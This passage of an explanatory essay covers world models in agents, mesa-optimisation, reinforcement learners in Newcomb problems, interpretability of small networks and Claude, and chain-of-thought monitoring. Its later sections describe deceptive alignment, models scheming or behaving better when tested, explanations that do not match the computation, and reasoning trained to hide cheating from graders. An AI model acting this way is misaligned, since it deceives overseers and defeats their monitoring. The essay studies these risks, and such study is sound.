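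They also tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem gave no guarantee for these agents. However, the experimenters had built the agents to plan with an explicit model of the environment. The experiment therefore shows that one can recover an existing model from an agent's behaviour, but doesn't test whether an agent built without a model acquires one.

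Representation theorems such as Savage's assume that an agent's preferences are consistent, and the beliefs they assign to the agent can be completely false. Richens and colleagues instead assume that the agent succeeds. Success depends on the world as well as the agent, so the probabilities they recover are approximately the true ones.

### Chance, averages and memory

Real agents sometimes act at random and seldom see everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that randomise, $\delta$ must be below 0.5, because a robot that tossed a fair coin to choose between red and blue would succeed half the time whatever $k$ was. The best possible chance of success is at most 1, so the coin-tosser would always have at least half of it, without any information about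 how often the door opens.

Cifuentes also requires less of the agent. There are $2^{100}$ possible sequences of results for 100 pushes, and each of the experimenter's goals, written out in full, is a list of all of them. Goals that offer a choice between only two sequences are enough.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the requirement that the agent do well on every goal with one about its average, and describes the results as selection theorems in Wentworth's sense. The agent bets on whether something will happen if it takes certain actions. Suppose the chance is 80 per cent. Betting the right way succeeds 80 per cent of the time and betting the wrong way 20 per cent. If the agent bets the wrong way with probability $w$, the share of the best possible success rate that it loses is

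$$\frac{w\,(0.8-0.2)}{0.8} = 0.75w$$

An agent that loses only 3 per cent on such bets is therefore wrong about which way to bet only 4 per cent of the time.

An agent that can't see everything may need memory to do well. Suppose a robot sees someone put the keys in either the left or the right drawer and then close both. The closed drawers look the same in either case. If the robot's memory is also in the same state, it will bet the same way in both cases and do badly in one. So a robot that does well in both must have a memory that distinguishes them. Similarly, Thornley's agent needs a memory because whether it should swap Oslo for Rome depends on what it has turned down.

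The conclusion depends heavily on which bets the agent faces. Nayebi shows that bets at even odds don't reveal an agent's exact probabilities, because the agent should bet the same way whether the chance is 60 or 90 per cent. Recovering them requires offering the agent a choice between the bet and lotteries with various known chances, like the bag of red balls used to measure a person's credence in rain. And if no bet depends on which drawer the keys are in, the robot can forget where they are without doing any worse on its bets.

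Even an exact model of what each action leads to may not tell us what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. If each of two pills cures half of all patients, they may cure the same patients or different ones. A doctor can choose well between the pills without knowing which, so we can't learn from her choices whether the other pill would have cured a particular patient.

### What it takes to contain a model

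Richens and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently general agent "must have learned" a predictive model of its environment. Block's table shows that this is true only in a weak sense. Suppose someone with unlimited paper writes down the right move for every goal and every history. An experimenter can see from the table that the entries change from blue to red when $k$ reaches 30, and estimate that the door opens on 29.5 per cent of pushes, although no entry contains that number. He would get the same estimate if the entries had come from coin tosses that happened to be right, though nobody would have learned anything about the door. The paper's title uses "contain", which is easier to defend than "learned".

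More generally, the experimenter uses only the agent function, so his procedure can't distinguish between programs that implement the same function. Richens and colleagues accept part of this, noting that they have proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly calls the term "world model" ambiguous and allows that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one.

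The same caution applies to a corollary that Nayebi calls "informational modularity". If some of a robot's tests are about drawers and others are about doors, its memory has to preserve the distinctions that matter to each group of tests. But the robot doesn't need separate memories for drawers and doors, because a single memory could hold all of these distinctions mixed together.

A limit on memory makes the table impossible, but it doesn't imply that the robot stores the figure of 30 per cent and looks it up when it plans. Storing the figure is one compact way to do well, but the robot might instead have fifty rules for fifty kinds of goal, each adjusted to a door that opens on 30 per cent of pushes, with the figure in none of them. The two designs could produce exactly the same behaviour in this building.

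As with the umbrella programs, the difference might appear if circumstances changed. If someone oiled the door and told the robot, it would need to make only one correction if it used a single stored figure, but fifty if it used fifty rules. An experimenter who watched how the robot responded would still learn only about its agent function. To find out whether the robot consults a stored figure, he would have to open it up, change the figure and see whether its plans changed. Researchers now try to do this with neural networks.

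## Trained systems from 2019: rewarded behaviour and the computation behind it

Developers train a modern AI system instead of writing out the steps it follows. The system is a neural network, a large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In reinforcement learning, the network produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. After enough repetitions, the weights amount to a program that usually scores well.

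The score is a norm on behaviour because it depends on the moves, sentences or code that the network produces. Training is therefore a rough version of the search for Russell and Subramanian's best program, with an algorithm in place of the designer. Like that search, it leaves open how the network computes its outputs and what it does in situations that never arise in training. A designer who had written the program herself could at least find these things out by reading it.

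### Red doors

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue that a network could do well in training while pursuing an objective that its developers never chose. They distinguish what a system was optimised to do from what it optimises for, if it optimises for anything. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in because a person searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap doesn't search for anything. They call a system an optimiser only if it internally searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system does this depends on its internal structure rather than its input-output behaviour.

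Training might produce a network of this kind because planning is useful for the task. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, and they call the standard it uses to choose between plans its mesa-objective. The programmers don't specify the mesa-objective. The training algorithm keeps whatever objective led to high scores in the training cases, which may differ from the objective the programmers used for scoring.

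In one example, a programmer rewards an agent for reaching doors in a series of mazes, and all the doors happen to be red. She then moves the agent to a maze with a blue door and some red objects that aren't doors.

| | Reward in training mazes | Reward in the new maze |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that seeks doors | 1 | 1 |
| Agent that seeks red things | 1 | 0 |

The two agents get the same reward however many red-doored mazes she uses. An agent that had memorised a route through each training maze would also earn full reward, but it would probably bump into walls in the new maze. The agent that seeks red things will find its way efficiently to the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about systems like the red-seeking agent, which stay competent in new situations but don't pursue the aim their developers intended.

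In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported training an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the far right, as one would expect if it had learned to go right. They could observe this behaviour without knowing whether the agent contained a search or an objective.

Likewise, a network in the mazes could reliably approach red things because of fifty separate habits of turning towards red, with no planning, and it would go just as wrong in the new maze. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. They also accept a version of Shah's point about the twitching robot, since even a bottle cap maximises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. They add that an objective a system actually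 uses to choose its outputs would help to predict its behaviour in new situations.

Deceptive alignment is a harder case. Suppose a network has some other aim and an accurate model of what its developers reward. It might produce the rewarded behaviour to serve its own aim, for as long as it expects them to be scoring or correcting it. Adding blue doors to the training mazes would fix the agent that seeks red things, but not this one, because it would go to the blue doors too.

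In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research report that several leading language models sometimes deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information in controlled tests. Training OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against scheming cut the rate of this behaviour from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. OpenAI cautions that models may behave better when they recognise a test. A network that had learned to spot tests could therefore produce the same low rate as one that had learned to be honest, which makes the rate weaker evidence of honesty than it appears.

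### What the overseer can see

If a trained system does choose its acts to get a high score, its choice in Newcomb's problem can depend on two decision theories, as Oesterheld (2019) argues in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*. The agent uses one to predict its score, and the overseer who gives the score uses the other to estimate how much good the act did.

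Take a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time, with the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1 million. If the overseer sees how much money the agent ends up with, her score simply reflects the money, and her decision theory makes no difference. An agent that follows EDT compares

$$\text{one box: } 0.9\times1{,}000{,}000 = 900{,}000$$

$$\text{both: } 0.1\times1{,}001{,}000 + 0.9\times1{,}000 = 101{,}000$$

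and takes one box. An agent that follows CDT takes both, since that adds $1,000 to the money and hence to the score.

Now suppose someone invests the money out of sight, and the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took, so she has to estimate how much it got. If she estimates by EDT, she gives a score of 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both. Even an agent that follows CDT will then take one box, because its choice directly causes the score. If she estimates by CDT, taking both always scores 1,000 more, and even an agent that follows EDT will take both.

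| Overseer sees | Agent follows | Overseer follows | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money | EDT | Either theory | One box |
| The money | CDT | Either theory | Both boxes |
| Only the choice | Either theory | EDT | One box |
| Only the choice | Either theory | CDT | Both boxes |

Oesterheld proves that the pattern holds generally. Write $R$ for the score, $U$ for the overseer's utility and $a$ for the act. When the overseer observes so much that knowing the act wouldn't change her estimate of $U$, the agent in effect maximises $U$ by its own theory, that is, $\mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$ or $\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(a)]$. When she bases the score on the act alone, the only connection between act and score is causal, so

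$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid a] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid do(a)]$$

and the agent's own theory drops out.

A causal overseer who has seen the agent take both boxes agrees with the evidential theorist that it has probably got only $1,000. But if she scores by that estimate, she teaches the agent to take one box, which she thinks is irrational. To teach it to take both, she has to score it as if its choice were no evidence about what is in the opaque box. For example, she could give 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both, although she doesn't believe that people who take both get anything like that on average.

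The finding bears on how developers score AI systems. A person who rates a model's advice before anyone has followed it judges only the act, while a program that runs the model's code to check that it works tests an outcome. Oesterheld concludes that developers who want the overseer's decision theory to determine the system's behaviour must have her score acts before she observes their outcomes, though this makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. If she considers both act and outcome, the developers have to get both her decision theory and the system's right.

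The proof covers a single decision by an agent that already has beliefs about the world and follows a known decision theory. Most reinforcement learners don't start out with either.

### Learning to take both boxes

A simple reinforcement learner keeps a running average of the reward it has received for each act. It usually takes the act with the highest average but occasionally tries another. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) tested unmodified learners on Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The learners settled on the acts with the highest expected utility.

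This could lead a learner to take one box. If the predictor forecasts every act equally well, including the occasional experiments, the learner finds a million dollars nearly every time it takes one box and almost never when it takes both. It then behaves as EDT recommends just by comparing the average payoffs of the two choices.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study a different predictor, which knows the learner's policy but not how a particular random choice will turn out. They think this is more realistic for AI, because someone with a program's source code can work out how often it will do something but may be unable to foresee its random numbers. In their version, the opaque box is worth 10 or nothing and the transparent box is worth 5. If the learner takes one box with probability $x$, the opaque box is full with probability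 $x$, so the average rewards are

$$\text{one box: } 10x \qquad\qquad \text{both: } 10x + 5$$

Taking both boxes is better by 5 whatever $x$ is. A learner that compares its averages will therefore take both more and more often. But its average reward over all its choices is

$$x\cdot 10x + (1-x)(10x+5) = 5 + 5x$$

which falls from 10 to 5 as $x$ goes from 1 to 0. By always moving towards the act that pays more, the learner halves its income.

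The two predictors differ in whether they foresee an experiment. The same difference mattered for Jeffrey's ratifiable decisions, where the answer depended on whether the predictor could foresee a last-minute slip. Bell and colleagues prove a theorem that makes the link exact. Let $q_\pi(a)$ be the average reward for act $a$ when the environment is responding to policy $\pi$. If a learner's estimates become accurate, and it comes to take the act with the highest estimate almost always, then it can settle on a policy $\pi$ only if

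$$\pi(a) > 0 \;\text{ implies }\; q_\pi(a) = \max_b q_\pi(b)$$

Every act that the learner ever takes under its final policy must be a best act given that policy, which makes the policy ratifiable. If some other act were better, the learner would eventually discover this and switch to it, so its policy wouldn't be final.

Ratifiability here describes the policies at which learning can stop. The learner doesn't represent it or test for it. The theorem also doesn't support ratifiability as a norm of rationality, because the only ratifiable policy in this version of Newcomb's problem is the worst one. If a learner stops experimenting, a weaker condition applies, which requires only that the acts it still takes be equally good. A learner that happened to be taking one box when it stopped experimenting could therefore keep taking one box.

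Bell and colleagues expect milder versions of this situation to be common. Suppose a self-driving car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning, and other drivers can't tell which. These tests may show that careful driving is better. But once thousands of these cars are on the road and everyone knows they are careful, people start to cut them off. The tests didn't measure this effect of being known to drive carefully.

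In some problems the learner never settles on a policy. In Death in Damascus, with a reward of 10 for surviving and 0 for meeting Death, the only ratifiable policy is to go to each city half the time. A learner that takes the act it rates highest on all but a small and shrinking share of occasions never mixes its acts evenly, so it can't settle on that policy or any other.

Learners that randomise more smoothly can do better. Bell and colleagues tested such learners on a version in which the man gets 5 instead of 0 if he meets Death in Aleppo. If he goes there with probability $x$, Aleppo is worth $10-5x$ and Damascus $10x$, which are equal when $x$ is two thirds. The learners chose each city with a probability that rose with its estimated value, and gradually became less random. If this happened slowly enough, they reliably settled near two thirds.

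These learners seem to fail on other problems too. In a form of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the learner, and a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. A learner that always played rock would always draw and get 0. But paper beats an opponent who always plays rock, so the learner moves away from rock. The only ratifiable policy is to play the three moves with equal probability, which is worth $(1-10)/3 = -3$ on average. In the experiments, the learners didn't settle on that policy either, and their most frequent move kept changing. Bell and colleagues conjecture that the learners never settle, but have proved this only for an artificial problem they built for the purpose.

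One remedy is to estimate the value of whole policies rather than of acts. A learner that compared "always one box" with "always both" would see average rewards of 10 and 5. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the theorem as a reason for evaluating policies more directly, and describes an agent that uses cautious estimates of expected value to plan in small Newcomb-like problems. Evaluating whole policies is harder when there are many of them, and most useful systems have far too many to try one at a time.

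Bell and colleagues studied simple learners, and developers train language models by other methods. But a similar pressure can arise there. Suppose a developer has a language model answer a Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of itself 16 times, where cooperating subtracts 1 point from the player and gives the other player 2. She pays each answer its average score against the other 15, and reinforces those that beat the group. If 10 answers cooperate and 6 defect, the scores are

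$$\text{cooperate: } \tfrac{9}{15}\times2 - 1 = 0.2 \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } \tfrac{10}{15}\times2 \approx 1.33$$

The developer therefore reinforces defection until every answer defects and scores 0, although each would have scored 1 if all had cooperated. If the model writes out its reasons before answering, she also reinforces whatever reasoning tends to end in defection, which could include arguments for causal decision theory.

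### Competence and preference in language models

A language model can describe what a theory recommends without recommending it, and can recommend an action without taking it. In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems that measures competence and preference separately. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the dataset is now called DTBench and has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of which Oesterheld wrote himself.

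Of these, 407 test competence and have objectively correct answers. For example, a question might ask which boxes a follower of CDT would take in a given situation, and causal and evidential theorists would agree on the answer. A second expert checked every question. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether the model recommends taking one box. These have no agreed answers, so Epoch AI leaves them out of the score and records only how often a model's answers match EDT.

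Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues reported in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (August 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of the 407 competence questions correctly, missing about eight. Random guessing would get 40 per cent right. Language models have therefore nearly mastered this test of decision theory, but a model could answer every question correctly and still favour either theory.

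It could also fail to satisfy either theory's standards for beliefs. In another of Cooper and colleagues' tests, one copy of a model gives the probability of a claim, and a second copy gives the probability that both that claim and another are true. The second probability should never be higher. The test includes 567 constraints of various kinds that the researchers checked by hand, and even the best models are still far from perfectly consistent. So a model that can say which act maximises expected utility may report probabilities that no single expected utility maximiser could have.

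Preferences are harder to interpret. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, an informal test from 2025, found that all the major models it tested endorsed taking one box, but its author warned that a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones. Some pilot results also suggested that models were less inclined to cooperate with a twin than to take one box, although the two problems have the same structure. If those results are right, the models weren't applying one theory to both problems and might have been repeating what people usually write about each.

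Oesterheld's earlier analysis suggests another explanation. A recommendation in a chat is an act, and developers often train models on ratings of such acts. If the raters see only the text, a model may recommend taking one box because the raters prefer that answer, whatever theory it would follow if it were choosing between boxes itself. An experimenter could test how the model chooses by giving it real choices with real predictors, but she would learn only about its agent function unless she could also examine its internal computation.

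### Adding on a clock

Researchers can look inside small networks fairly well. They often study addition modulo 12, which works like a clock face: 8 + 6 = 2 because six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock. Earlier work found that some networks trained on such sums place each number at an angle on a circle and add the angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) showed that very similar networks often compute the sums in a different way.

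The *clock* method turns one number's angle by the other's. If $w$ is the angle for one hour, the network can get the position of $a+b$ by multiplying coordinates, using identities such as

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

The *pizza* method uses the point halfway between the two numbers instead. On a clock face, the point halfway between 8 and 6 lies on the line that runs from 1 through the centre to 7. The point halfway between 11 and 3, which also add up to 2, lies on the same line. Each answer has its own line through the centre, so the network can get the answer from the line the point is on, much as you can tell which slice of a pizza an olive is on.

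The pizza method has a weakness. The numbers 4 and 10 also add up to 2, but they are opposite each other, so the point halfway between them is the centre, which lies on every line. In general, the distance of the halfway point from the centre is

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|$$

and the smaller it is, the weaker the network's evidence for the right answer. Zhong and colleagues found that networks often run several imperfect copies of the method side by side. This makes sense if the copies place the numbers on different circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle may be closer together on another.

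Both kinds of network give the right answers, so rewarding correct sums doesn't by itself determine which method a network uses. Zhong and colleagues found that the method can switch sharply with small changes to the network's width and to the strength of one of its components, details that its developers might have thought unimportant.

*The Clock and the Pizza* treats the two methods as qualitatively different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out the same, more abstract method, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies that the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 identify any whole number from 0 to 11. For 8 + 6 modulo 12, both remainders are 2. The numbers 2, 5, 8 and 11 leave remainder 2 after division by 3, and 2, 6 and 10 leave remainder 2 after division by 4, so the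 answer is 2.

These networks added modulo 59, which is prime, so exact remainders of this kind aren't available. But in one of the pizza networks from 2023, a group of units responded to numbers at intervals of about 59/15, or 3.93. A unit that responded strongly to one number also responded strongly to the numbers four above and four below it. Such a group narrows the answer down to roughly every fourth number, and groups with different intervals can rule out the remaining wrong answers. The paper finds the same pattern in a clock network.

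The two papers don't have to conflict, because whether two networks run the same algorithm depends partly on how much detail the description includes. The difference between clocks and pizzas is needed to explain why a network's output is less confident for 4 + 10 than for 8 + 6, but it can be ignored when describing what all these networks have in common. MacAskill raised a similar problem with his two calculators, and here it arises even when researchers can inspect every weight.

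### Inside a language model

Language models are far larger, so researchers work with simplified copies of them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. As *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes, they replaced parts of the network with a substitute in which only a few units are active at a time. This makes it easier to work out what each unit represents and then trace which units affect which on the way to an answer.

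When the model adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the rough size of the answer, and another works out that it must end in 5, because 6 + 9 does. Together these give 95. But when someone asks the model how it got the answer, it says it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them.

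Training rewarded the model for correct sums and good explanations of sums, and it produces both. The reward didn't require the explanation to match the calculation, so the mismatch isn't obviously dishonest. Friedman's billiard player, who said he just figured it out, gave less information, but at least he didn't describe a calculation he hadn't done.

The same methods can reveal something closer to deliberation. In one example from Lindsey and colleagues, the model writes the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Units for "rabbit" and "habit" are already active before it writes the first word, and the line then leads up to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the units for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". An experimenter could test the robot with the sticky door in the same way.

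The result is good evidence that the model represents possible endings in advance and that these representations influence what it writes. It is weaker evidence that the model compares the endings, as Skyrms's deliberators compare their options at every step. To find out whether a model facing Newcomb's predictor reasons causally or evidentially, a researcher would have to find where it represents the probability that the opaque box is full, then check whether that probability changes when the model considers taking one box instead of both. It should change under EDT but not under CDT. This would be much harder than tracing how a model does a sum. Even on the prompts they tried, Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account of the model's computation only about a quarter of the time, and a simplified copy of a model may reach the same answer through a different computation.

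### Written reasoning

Many newer models write out a *chain of thought*, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer, whereas the explanation of the sum came after the answer. The model produces its answer partly from the text it has already written, so the chain of thought can be part of the computation. Someone who multiplies two large numbers on paper relies on her written working in the same way.

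However, a model's answer may also depend on things that its written reasoning leaves out. Suppose an experimenter adds a hint to a hard question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model changes its answer from B to C without mentioning the professor, its reasoning has omitted something that affected the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models this way in 2025 and found that both usually left out the hint.

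Omissions matter because developers read chains of thought to catch bad intentions. OpenAI said its results on scheming relied on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning. One encouraging finding is that models are poor at deliberately shaping this text. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests in which researchers gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to think through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Most of the models followed such instructions less than 10 per cent of the time in their reasoning, but did much better in their final answers.

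A model that can't avoid a word on request will probably find it hard to disguise a plan. But the test only measures how well a model controls what it writes, and a model with little control may still leave out some of its reasoning. The finding also may not last, since InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found models harder to monitor as they become more capable.

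Training could also make the chain of thought less informative. Suppose a grader reads it and gives a low score whenever it mentions cheating on a test. A model can avoid the low score by not cheating, or by cheating without writing about it, and the grader may reward both equally. The reasoning then becomes another output the model is trained to get right, as the explanation of the sum was. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes this guideline as a way to stop models from evading monitoring of their reasoning.
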